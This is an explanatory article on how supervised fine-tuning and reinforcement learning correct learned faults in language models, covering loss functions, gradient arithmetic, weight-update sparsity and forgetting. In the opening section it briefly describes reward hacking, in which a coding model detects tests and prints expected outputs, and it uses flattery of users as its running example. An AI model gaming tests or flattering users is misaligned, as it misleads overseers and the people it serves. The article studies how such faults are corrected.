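# Correcting Learned Behaviour in Language Models: Supervised Fine-Tuning Compared with Reinforcement Learning

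## How do supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning change what a model does?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material so that it answers questions, follows instructions or writes code. Fine-tuning is also the usual way to correct a bad habit discovered in a finished model. Most fine-tuning uses two families of methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes each of them more or less likely according to a score.

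Both methods change a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Researchers disagree about whether the two methods produce different kinds of correction. Much of the disagreement is about how much of any difference comes from the algorithm and how much from the training data. Part of the answer follows from the algebra of the two methods.

### Policies and faults

For each position in a response, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model thus assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x, and this distribution, written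 π(y | x), is its policy. The term comes from RL, where, as *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes, researchers commonly treat the next-token distribution as a stochastic policy. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) treat the prompt as the state and the response as the action, in an episode that lasts one step.

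On this view, a fault lies in the probabilities a model assigns to possible responses. A model flatters its users if it assigns most of the probability to gushing responses when somebody presents a mediocre poem. Honest responses usually still have a small probability.

A model can learn faults from the text it imitates or from the rewards it receives. People with very different aims and abilities wrote the text on which models train. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. If human raters give higher marks to answers that agree with them, training on those marks teaches the model to agree. If a coding model is scored on passing tests, it can get full marks by writing code that recognises the tests and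 prints the expected output. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Correcting a fault such as flattery means shifting probability from bad responses to good ones on the prompts where the fault appears, and preferably also on similar prompts missing from the training data. Developers can't delete flattery like a line of code, because the weights that produce it also produce the rest of the model's behaviour.

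### The objectives

SFT starts from a file of prompts with a response supplied for each. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both families, write the goal as minimising the cross-entropy loss:

SFT loss = − average, over supplied pairs (x, y), of log π(y | x)

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The loss is computed for each token of the supplied text, and it is high wherever the model gave that token a low probability.

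RL fine-tuning needs a scoring rule where SFT needs responses. The rule may be a program that checks answers, or a reward model, which is a second network that developers have trained to predict human judgements. The goal is the highest average reward over the model's own responses, and the standard way of climbing towards it is the policy gradient. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set its loss beside that of SFT:

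RL loss = − average, over prompts x and responses y sampled from π, of A(x, y) × log π(y | x)

Here the advantage, A(x, y), is how much better the response scored than the average response to the same prompt. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The two losses share the term log π(y | x). They differ in the number that multiplies it and in where y comes from. RL trains on on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained. SFT normally trains on off-policy data, which come from people, other models or earlier versions of the same model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a language model for mathematics, describes a range of training methods by their data source, reward function and gradient coefficient, which is always 1 for SFT.

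One more quantity is necessary before the variants make sense. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over responses y of P(y) × log (P(y) / Q(y))

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and its value depends on which of them comes first.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the RL algorithm used in many comparisons with SFT. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an extra network to estimate how well the model does on average. GRPO drops that network, which saves the memory for one set of weights (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Instead, it samples a group of responses to each prompt (64 in the original work), subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.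 The result is the response's advantage, which is applied to every token in it. If one of eight responses has reward 1 and the other seven have reward 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has one of −0.38. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one round of updates, and a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model discourages drift from the starting point.

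Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues began from a common RL goal, which is to maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π₀. This problem has an exact solution: multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(reward / β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives β log (π / π₀) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and the extra term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on pairs, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

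DPO loss = − average of log s( β log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

where s is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its gradient raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Since the pairs sit in a fixed file, they become off-policy as training proceeds, even if the starting model wrote them. Some papers count DPO as RL because of the goal from which it derives. Jiang and colleagues keep the name for methods that sample as they go.

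### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a flawed business plan, and the model has only three possible answers, each a single choice with its own logit. It gives a flattering answer with probability 0.90, an honest one with probability 0.09 and some other wrong answer with probability 0.01.

The SFT file contains the honest answer. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of the loss on the logits as the model's probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the supplied answer and 0 elsewhere. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the honest answer's logit up by 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 and the other two down by 0.90 and 0.01.

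For RL, suppose the honest answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The average reward is then the probability of the honest answer, p = 0.09. *STARE* (2026) works through the softmax derivative, which gives how p changes with each logit. For the honest answer's logit, the derivative is p(1 − p) = 0.09 × 0.91 ≈ 0.082. For any other answer's logit, it is −p times that answer's probability.

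| Push on the logit of | flattering answer | honest answer | other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the honest answer | −0.90 | +0.91 | −0.01 |
| Plain policy gradient, expected | −0.081 | +0.082 | −0.001 |
| GRPO, expected, very large groups | −0.283 | +0.286 | −0.003 |

Every figure in the policy-gradient row is 0.09 times the SFT figure above it, up to rounding. The reason is a line of calculus. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so:

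gradient of p = p × gradient of log p

When one answer earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, RL maximises p, the probability of the good answer, while SFT on that answer maximises log p. The RL gradient is therefore the SFT gradient multiplied by p, and this holds for every weight in the network as well as for the three logits. Sampling shows why. In 91 draws out of 100, the model gives a wrong answer, the reward is 0 and the plain policy gradient makes no update. In the other nine, it makes exactly the SFT update. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) makes the general point that most RL on language models looks like supervised learning on outputs that the model itself generated.

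*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites SFT as a policy gradient that rewards only an exact match with the supplied answer. The reward is 1 divided by the model's probability of that answer. Here, the division multiplies the push by 11. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same feature as SFT giving every supplied answer the same, maximal advantage, however well the model already does.

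GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the size of the gap. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the weights that different objectives place on the gradient of p. The plain policy gradient has weight 1, maximum likelihood (the SFT principle) has 1/p, and GRPO has 1/√(p(1 − p)). For the honest answer, GRPO's weight is 3.5, which raises the push from 0.082 to 0.286 and cuts SFT's lead from a factor of 11 to about 3. The 0.286 figure assumes very large groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact expected update for groups of any size. With eight samples, its formula gives 0.193, partly because a group with no honest answers has identical rewards and contributes nothing. Once the honest answer's probability exceeds one half, GRPO pushes harder than SFT. At a probability of 0.90,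 GRPO's push is 0.30 and SFT's is 0.10.

On a single prompt, this factor works like a smaller learning rate. Davis and Recht note that with only one question, all of these objectives pose the same problem. With many prompts, the factor determines which of them most influence training. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, but Razin and colleagues point out that this does not restore the contribution of a prompt whose own gradient is tiny. Plain RL therefore has the least effect on the prompts where the fault is most entrenched.

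Experiments on this weighting seem at first to contradict each other. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports a test on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, where the exact likelihood is available for comparison. Starting from low accuracy, the plain policy gradient made almost no progress even with many samples. A version that averaged over only the successful samples, which brings the weight close to 1/p, nearly matched ordinary supervised training. Wu and colleagues, however, saw gains from removing the 1/p weight, which they did by multiplying the SFT loss on each token by the token's current probability. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 31.6, compared with 18.0 under ordinary SFT.

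Differences in the data probably explain the conflict. In the ImageNet test, a low probability of success meant that the picture was hard, but the label was still right. In a written solution, a low-probability token may carry the key step, be one of several interchangeable phrasings, or be a mistake. Li and colleagues observe that SFT corrects all of these with the same force. GRPO's weighting may matter little in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) removed both the division by the standard deviation and the adjustment for length in runs with a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, compared with 0.526 for standard GRPO. The two runs differ from each other by 0.015, so the gains over standard GRPO may be noise.

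The example so far has had one good answer, but real questions have many, and then the two methods differ in the direction of their pushes as well as the size. For example, the honest answer might have two equally acceptable wordings, a natural one with probability 0.08 and a stiff one with probability 0.01. If the SFT file contains the stiff wording, SFT pushes it up by 0.99 and pushes the natural one *down* by 0.08, as if it were an error. RL with a checker that accepts both pushes the natural wording up by 0.073 and the stiff one up by 0.009. This matters a great deal for responses of realistic length, because the exact response in an SFT file is nearly always a rare one among many that would have been acceptable. A text of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000 as a whole. If the file instead contained the model's own honest answers, in the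 proportions in which the model gives them, SFT would at first push in the same direction as RL, so the difference in direction comes from the data.

The three answers also show why the order matters in a KL divergence. Suppose training lowers the probability of the flattering answer to 0.001 and raises that of the honest one to 0.989. The divergence is 5.9 with the old policy first and 2.4 with the new policy first. As the correction nears completion and the flattering answer's probability approaches zero, the first figure grows without limit, while the second never exceeds 2.41. SFT minimises a divergence with the data first, which penalises the model for giving low probability to any answer in the file. The penalty in GRPO and in the goal behind DPO puts the trained model first. With a large β, this penalty can also stop a correction halfway. Under the exact solution above, the honest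 answer reaches 99.95 per cent with β = 0.1 but only 42 per cent with β = 0.5.

### Two differences that comparisons run together

Replacing SFT with GRPO changes at least two things at once: where the responses come from, and whether training explicitly makes bad responses less likely. Methods exist for all four combinations of these two choices.

| | Off-policy responses | On-policy responses |
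|---|---|---|
| Reinforces good responses only | SFT | "1–0 REINFORCE": sample, keep the correct responses, imitate them |
| Also pushes bad responses down | DPO, SimPO (a related method for pairs) | GRPO |

SFT also lowers the probability of the flattering answer, because probabilities must sum to one and raising the honest answer takes from the others in proportion to what they hold. Training can instead penalise a particular bad response directly. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that this raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. If the model samples the flattering answer and training penalises it, nine tenths of the upward push goes to the honest answer, as intended. If the model samples the other wrong answer, the same penalty raises the flattering answer ten times as much as the honest one. DPO avoids this when it trains on a pair of honest and flattering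 answers. Its first update raises the honest answer's logit and lowers the flattering answer's by the same amount, β/2, whatever their probabilities, and leaves the third answer's logit unchanged.

The second difference is also smaller than it looks when the data is on-policy. Subtracting the average reward gives every failure a negative advantage, but this only reduces sampling noise. The expected gradient is unchanged, so the plain policy gradient takes the same step on average whether or not it penalises failures. With off-policy data, the effect of the penalties does not average out, and adding rejected responses changes the objective.

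Some experiments separate the effect of where the responses come from from the effect of using negative examples. *DeepSeekMath* compared two forms of rejection sampling, in which the model imitates only sampled answers that are correct. One form sampled from the initial model, and the other, on-policy form sampled from the current model at each step. The two did about equally well early in training, when the models were nearly identical, but the on-policy form did clearly better later. Both used the same loss, so the gain came from the data. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of the two factors on science questions and found that the source of the responses, rather than the negative examples, accounted for how much the model forgot. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), which measured how well models learned human preferences,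 found that on-policy data and negative examples both help and complement each other. These results are compatible because which factor matters depends on what one measures. Comparing only SFT with GRPO changes both factors at once, so it cannot show which one caused a difference.

### Depth and breadth

The breadth of a correction is the number of untrained situations it covers. A model that has learned to be honest about business plans may or may not be honest about poems or medical symptoms. We cannot predict this from the arithmetic above, because it covers only the logits of a single prompt. In a real network all prompts share the same weights, so an update on one prompt also changes the answers to others, and neither loss includes the size of those changes.

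The depth of a correction is how hard it is to undo. Training has *suppressed* a behaviour if it no longer appears but an unusual prompt or a little more training easily brings it back, and has *removed* it if nobody can bring it back. Removal is harder to show, because the evidence is only that every attempt so far has failed, and weak attempts may fail even when the behaviour is merely suppressed.

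Researchers use "deep" in several senses. Some mean how many weights changed, by how much and in which layers. Others mean how far into the response the change extends. A correction may alter only the opening words, so that a model which now begins honestly will still flatter at length if someone writes a flattering first sentence for it. A third sense is how well the change survives later training. A change can be deep in one sense but not in another. For example, a large change in the weights may affect only the first few tokens. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change was a poor predictor even of how much a model had forgotten.

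How well a correction resists being undone also depends on the training that follows. The corrected model above gives the flattering answer a probability of 0.001. SFT on a flattering example pushes that answer's logit up by 0.999, almost the largest push possible. A plain policy gradient that rewards flattery pushes it up by about 0.001, roughly a thousandth as much, because the model hardly ever produces a flattering answer to reward.

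## How much of the network does each method change?

The most direct way to compare the two methods inside the network is to line up a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and count the ones that are still the same. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, did this mostly with models that developers had published at successive stages of training. They define update sparsity as the share of weights that training leaves alone:

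update sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (number of weights)

A weight counted as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001 (10⁻⁵). A sparse update, which changes only a small share of the weights, does not make the model itself sparse, because the network still uses the weights that training left unchanged.

By this measure, RL left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged, and SFT only 6 to 15 per cent. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO and three other methods that train on a fixed dataset as RL, and the 96.0 per cent comes from one of these, KTO, a relative of DPO. For the models that sampled their own responses during training, the range is 68.5 to 86.0 per cent. The 86.0 per cent is from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained to reason with more than 8,000 steps of GRPO, applied to a pretrained model without SFT first.

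In nearly every weight matrix (a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another), a similar share of the weights changed, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full-rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts, and the updates averaged over 99 per cent of the highest possible rank. A full-rank update can still be simple, because rank counts every direction, however small the change along it. One strong pattern with a little noise added is full-rank, for example. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites earlier studies that find most of RL's gain in reasoning in the single strongest direction of each update. Rank also does not distinguish the methods, because Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every algorithm they tried.

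### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether it was enough to train only the weights that had changed. After a full run, they went back to the starting model and repeated the run with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight that had ended the first run unchanged. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an on-policy method that also rewards intermediate steps. The restricted runs did at least as well as the full ones on every test, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. The final weights had the same values as in the full run for 94.0 per cent of weights with DPO and 90.5 per cent with PRIME, and all of them matched at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

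The agreement is less striking than it looks, partly because the frozen weights match by construction. In the published DPO model, 81 per cent of the weights did not change. If the experimental run was similar, only about two thirds of the weights that were free to change ended at the same values. The looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is also generous. Both runs used a learning rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, and even at that maximum a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move 10⁻⁴. The finding that freezing most of the network did not reduce accuracy is more reliable.

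Separate runs also tend to change many of the same weights, though the overlap is well short of what a fixed set of "RL weights" would produce. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60 per cent of their changed weights, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. When the data, the seed and the algorithm all differed, PRIME changed 59 per cent of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance.

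The experiments in the paper that best separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data break the usual pairing of SFT with outside data and RL with the model's own outputs. SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91.2 per cent of the weights unchanged, and a version that kept sampling new answers during training left 69.4 per cent unchanged. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7 per cent unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO variant made almost no difference (68.8 per cent without it, 69.8 with it). Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sparse updates come mainly from training on data close to the current policy, whatever the loss. Some of these comparisons rest on published models that also differ in other ways, one of which turned out to matter a good deal.

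### What rounding hides

Most developers store and run models in bf16, a 16-bit format that uses one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Seven bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the steps between 0.5 and 1 are 0.5/128, or about 0.0039. A weight of 0.75 has 0.7461 and 0.7539 as its neighbours. Values in between round to the nearest storable value, so a change of less than half a step, about 0.002, leaves the stored weight at 0.75.

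RL makes very small changes to a model's weights. The optimiser Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and a typical learning rate for RL is 3 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, a weight of 0.75 stored in bf16 needs about 650 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. Most weights are much smaller and need fewer steps, because bf16 values are closer together at smaller magnitudes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports median weights between 0.010 and 0.018 for five models. A weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps.

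If the weights are stored only in bf16, very small updates are lost to rounding. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that such training needs a larger learning rate to compensate. The standard arrangement keeps a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, where small updates add up, and rounds to bf16 only for the computation. Miahi and Belilovsky also studied RL with this arrangement. About 99 per cent of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step of their GRPO runs, yet about 99 per cent kept the same bf16 value from one step to the next. Training was updating nearly all the weights, but mostly by amounts too small for bf16 to record. The figure for unchanged weights covers a single step, so it can't be compared with the 68.5 to 96.0 per cent for whole runs.

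A fixed tolerance makes the count even less reliable, because a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ counts a weight of 10⁻⁶ as unchanged even if it doubles. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore count a weight as unchanged only if the relative difference is at most one part in a thousand. In bf16, this is equivalent to checking whether the stored bits are identical. By this measure, they find that 36 to 92 per cent of weights are unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after SFT.

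The gap between the methods remains with the new probe, but the measured share of weights that RL leaves unchanged is smaller. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, measured two published RL models with the old tolerance, and Zhu and colleagues measured the same models with the new probe. The unchanged share was 77 per cent with the old tolerance and 54 per cent with the new probe for DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, and 70 and 46 per cent for DeepCoder, a programming model. Results for the two methods overlap even with the old tolerance, since one SFT model in the *Sparsity Curse* table kept 60 per cent of its weights unchanged, while one RL model, from a different base, kept 47 per cent.

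Two experiments tested directly whether rounding causes the sparsity. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more changes would clear the rounding threshold, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in 32 bits, and the resulting models performed identically but showed no sparsity. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), a method for sending weight updates between machines, relies on the same effect, in which a 32-bit update can be nearly dense while its bf16 version is about 99 per cent sparse.

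This weakens the original comparison. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL usually runs at lower learning rates than SFT because larger policy updates destabilise training, as rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ did in their own runs. Some of the difference in sparsity between published SFT and RL models may therefore reflect the learning rates their developers chose. Miahi and Belilovsky also tested the effect of training on older responses. When the responses were up to 31 steps out of date, over 98.5 per cent of weights still kept their bf16 value at each step. Slightly stale responses are still close to what the current policy would produce, so this does not contradict what Mukherjee and colleagues found with data from elsewhere.

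### Why the changes are small to begin with

Rounding explains why small changes vanish from the record. It does not explain why the source of the data should matter. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a reason based on how sensitive the model's responses are to each weight. For weight i, the sensitivity Fᵢ is the average, over the model's own responses, of the squared derivative of log π(y | x) with respect to that weight. They prove that

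size of the expected gradient on weight i ≤ S × √Fᵢ

The sensitivity is the same for SFT and RL, and only S depends on the method. In plain RL with rewards of 0 and 1, S is the typical spread of the rewards and can't exceed 0.5. In SFT, S measures the mismatch between the supplied responses and the policy, and it has no upper limit.

In the flawed business plan example, where the model gives the honest answer with probability 0.09, S is 0.29 for RL and 3.2 for SFT. The SFT value is 11 times the RL value, the same factor by which the two gradients differed earlier. When the probability of the honest answer rises to 0.9, S is 0.30 for RL and 0.33 for SFT, so the difference nearly disappears. This is consistent with the sparse updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found when they ran SFT on a model's own answers.

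However, a bound on a weight's gradients does not directly limit how far the weight moves. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight whose gradients are always small can move about as far as one whose gradients are always large.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes no such correction, so small gradients do mean small steps. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran RL with both SGD and AdamW, a common form of Adam. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the average score on six reasoning benchmarks was 55.8 with SGD and 55.6 with AdamW. AdamW changed about 9 per cent of the weights. Across all their experiments, SGD changed between 0.02 and 0.46 per cent, and the rank of its update was around 25 per cent of the maximum, compared with around 88 per cent for AdamW. The number of weights that RL changes therefore depends heavily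 on the optimiser, even when the model improves by about the same amount.

### Principal directions and the three gates

Zhu and colleagues regard sparsity as a side effect. What matters, in their view, is where RL puts its changes, and they describe this in terms of the principal directions of a weight matrix. A small matrix shows what these are:

W = [5 4; 4 5]

The matrix W = [5 4; 4 5] (the semicolon separates the rows) stretches the input (1, 1) ninefold, to (9, 9), and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. Every matrix splits this way into pairs of input and output directions, each with a stretching factor called a singular value. The directions with the largest singular values are the principal ones. Here the principal direction is (1, 1), with a singular value of 9.

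Now add a small update:

W + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5] = [5.5 3.5; 3.5 5.5]

All four weights have changed, but the new matrix still stretches (1, 1) ninefold. Only the factor for (1, −1) has changed, from 1 to 2. An update can therefore be dense and still leave the principal direction unchanged. Zhu and colleagues call such changes off-principal and use a theory of three "gates" to explain why RL makes them.

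The first gate, the KL anchor, limits how far the policy moves in a step. An RL update reweights responses that the model already gives, so the new policy stays close to the current one, and clipping has a similar effect where there is no explicit KL penalty. For a small change Δ in the weights,

KL(new policy ‖ current policy) ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the full table of sensitivities, of which the Fᵢ above are the diagonal entries. A limit on the divergence is therefore also a limit on the size of the weight change.

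The next gate is the geometry of the pretrained model, which determines where the weights move. Under the formula above, if the policy is 100 times as sensitive to one direction as to another, the same KL budget allows only a tenth of the distance along the more sensitive direction. Zhu and colleagues argue that principal directions are among the sensitive ones and that RL therefore moves mostly along others. Measuring sensitivity directly in a large reasoning model would take too much computation, so as a proxy they rebuild each matrix from its strongest directions alone and take the largest entries of the result as its "principal weights". In earlier work they cite, disturbing these weights sharply damaged a model's reasoning.

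The last gate is precision. Rounding to bf16 erases the smallest changes, so weights that changed only slightly appear unchanged. Zhu and colleagues stress that rounding only makes the pattern of larger and smaller changes visible, since their own training software kept its running totals in 32 bits. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends this account to training in which a teacher model guides a student on the student's own responses.

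The mathematics in *The Path Not Taken* supports less of this than the word "provably" in its subtitle suggests. In its main inequality, the sine of the angle by which the principal directions turn is at most the size of the update divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values. In the matrix above the gap is 8, so an update of size 0.1 can turn the principal direction by at most 0.7 degrees. But the inequality holds for any small update, including one from SFT at a low learning rate, so it shows only that small steps preserve the principal directions. The claim that RL steers around those directions rests on experiments.

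### The evidence that RL avoids principal directions

Zhu and colleagues compared the principal directions and singular values of several models before and after training. Both changed much more after SFT than after RL, which turned the principal directions only slightly and left the singular values almost the same. The clearest comparison is between two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, one trained with SFT and the other with RL, that had matching mathematics scores. Even there, a higher learning rate or training on responses from another model could also produce this contrast. The RL pattern also appeared in models trained to search the web or operate software, and in two trained with DPO and SimPO to follow instructions. Because DPO and SimPO need no fresh sampling, sampling alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

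RL's visible changes fell on principal weights less often than chance would predict, and on small weights more often. Rounding may account for part of this, because principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a larger change before its stored bf16 value changes. A count of stored changes can't distinguish a weight that RL did not change from one that it changed too little to alter the stored value.

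Restricting which weights can change during training avoids this difficulty. Zhu and colleagues ran RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, allowing a different set of weights to change in each run. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks after 500 training steps.

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 58.6 |
| Principal weights only | 50% | 55.4 |
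| Non-principal weights only | 50% | 56.9 |
| Non-principal or small weights | 74% | 58.4 |
| Random choice of the same size | 74% | 56.9 |

The results fall in the order the theory predicts, but the differences are small. RL restricted to principal weights finished 1.5 points behind RL restricted to the others, so RL works better on non-principal weights but doesn't depend on them. *GCPO* (2026) shows that over a single run, RL updates lie mostly outside the principal directions but overlap with them in bursts, which often come before a fall in accuracy on held-out problems. The more the experimenters amplified this overlap, the further accuracy fell.

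An experiment in *The Path Not Taken* tests whether the layout of the pretrained weights determines which weights RL changes. Some matrices in a language model act one after the other, so one can rotate the output of the first and build the reverse rotation into the second. The two rotations cancel exactly, which changes the numbers in the matrices but not what the model computes. Zhu and colleagues did this to two layers of a four-billion-parameter model, and in one of them they also shuffled the attention heads, the parallel units within the layer. Then they ran RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap dropped to chance in the two altered layers but stayed high in all the others.

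They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry steers the updates. The result does show that the positions of the updates depend on how the weights represent the model, and not only on what the model computes. It is weaker evidence about principal directions, because a rotation of this kind leaves a matrix's singular values unchanged. The rotation also redistributes large and small values among the individual weights, which by itself would change which weights clear the rounding threshold.

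### Merging models trained separately

Developers often merge SFT models by averaging or adding their weight changes, to pool their skills without more training. *Sparsity Curse*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, tried several standard merging methods on a pair of seven-billion-parameter SFT models and a pair of RL models of the same size. On school mathematics, every method beat the average score of the two original SFT models but fell short of the average score of the two original RL models. The RL result is surprising if RL changes few weights and tends to change similar ones each time, because such changes should be easy to combine.

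They trace the failure to the directions of the updates. In each layer, the changes made by two separate RL runs were nearly orthogonal, so you can predict almost nothing about one from the other. This is compatible with the overlaps that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because two runs can change many of the same weights by unrelated amounts, sometimes in opposite directions. The comparison covers only one pair of each kind, and the SFT pair had more room to improve because its scores started low. Still, a developer who has trained one RL correction for flattery and another for reward hacking can't assume that adding the two weight changes will give a model with both corrections. Wu, Li and colleagues propose a merging method that accounts for how sensitive the model is to each weight, and it does substantially better on RL models than the standard methods.

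### What the changed weights reveal about a correction

The share of weights that a correction changes does not show how deep the correction goes. In the 32-bit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues changed only the number format and obtained models with the same performance, some with sparse updates and some with dense ones. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero changed only 14 per cent of the pretrained model's weights, yet it produced a model that reasons at length. The size of a weight change is no better a guide, as its weak link to forgetting suggested. To find out whether a corrected behaviour can return, one has to test the behaviour itself.

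The changed weights do not show where in the network a fault was. Suppose RL has taught a model to stop flattering and changed 20 per cent of its weights. Those weights are in every layer, and they also reflect whatever else the model learned in training, such as a different tone or response length. If the training were repeated with a different random seed, perhaps only 60 per cent of the same weights would change. The flattery may also have come largely from weights that did not change, if the training corrected it by changing their inputs.

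The retraining experiments show that training a small set of weights is enough, but not that those particular weights are necessary. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.1 per cent of a model's weights before training, by sensitivity alone, and training only those recovered 85 per cent of the gain from full RL. Training 5 per cent recovered 99 per cent. They point out that the subset that is sufficient for learning need not be unique, and the scores of the restricted runs in the table above support this. To locate flattery in particular weights, researchers would have to restore those weights to their old values and find that the flattery returned while the other effects of training remained.

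## Why does reinforcement learning stay closer to the original model?

A correction can damage abilities that have nothing to do with the fault. A model trained not to flatter users may write worse code or refuse fewer dangerous requests, even if its training data included no code or dangerous requests. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. Most experiments on forgetting teach a model a new skill instead of correcting a fault, but they measure how much the model's other abilities change, which a developer correcting a fault also needs to know.

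### The comparison behind "RL's Razor"

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can in a simulator. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. For the language tasks, the RL method was GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, SFT trained the model to imitate stronger models' answers, which were filtered for correctness.

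More aggressive training usually makes a model learn more and forget more, so comparing a single run of each method would prove little. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between the new task and the old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics. Models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on the chemistry questions.

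Finding out what drives forgetting took far more training runs than were practical with a language model, so the researchers built a toy version. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and checked whether it still recognised the clothes. The digit task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct, just as a real question can have many acceptable responses. RL rewarded any correct answer. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones.

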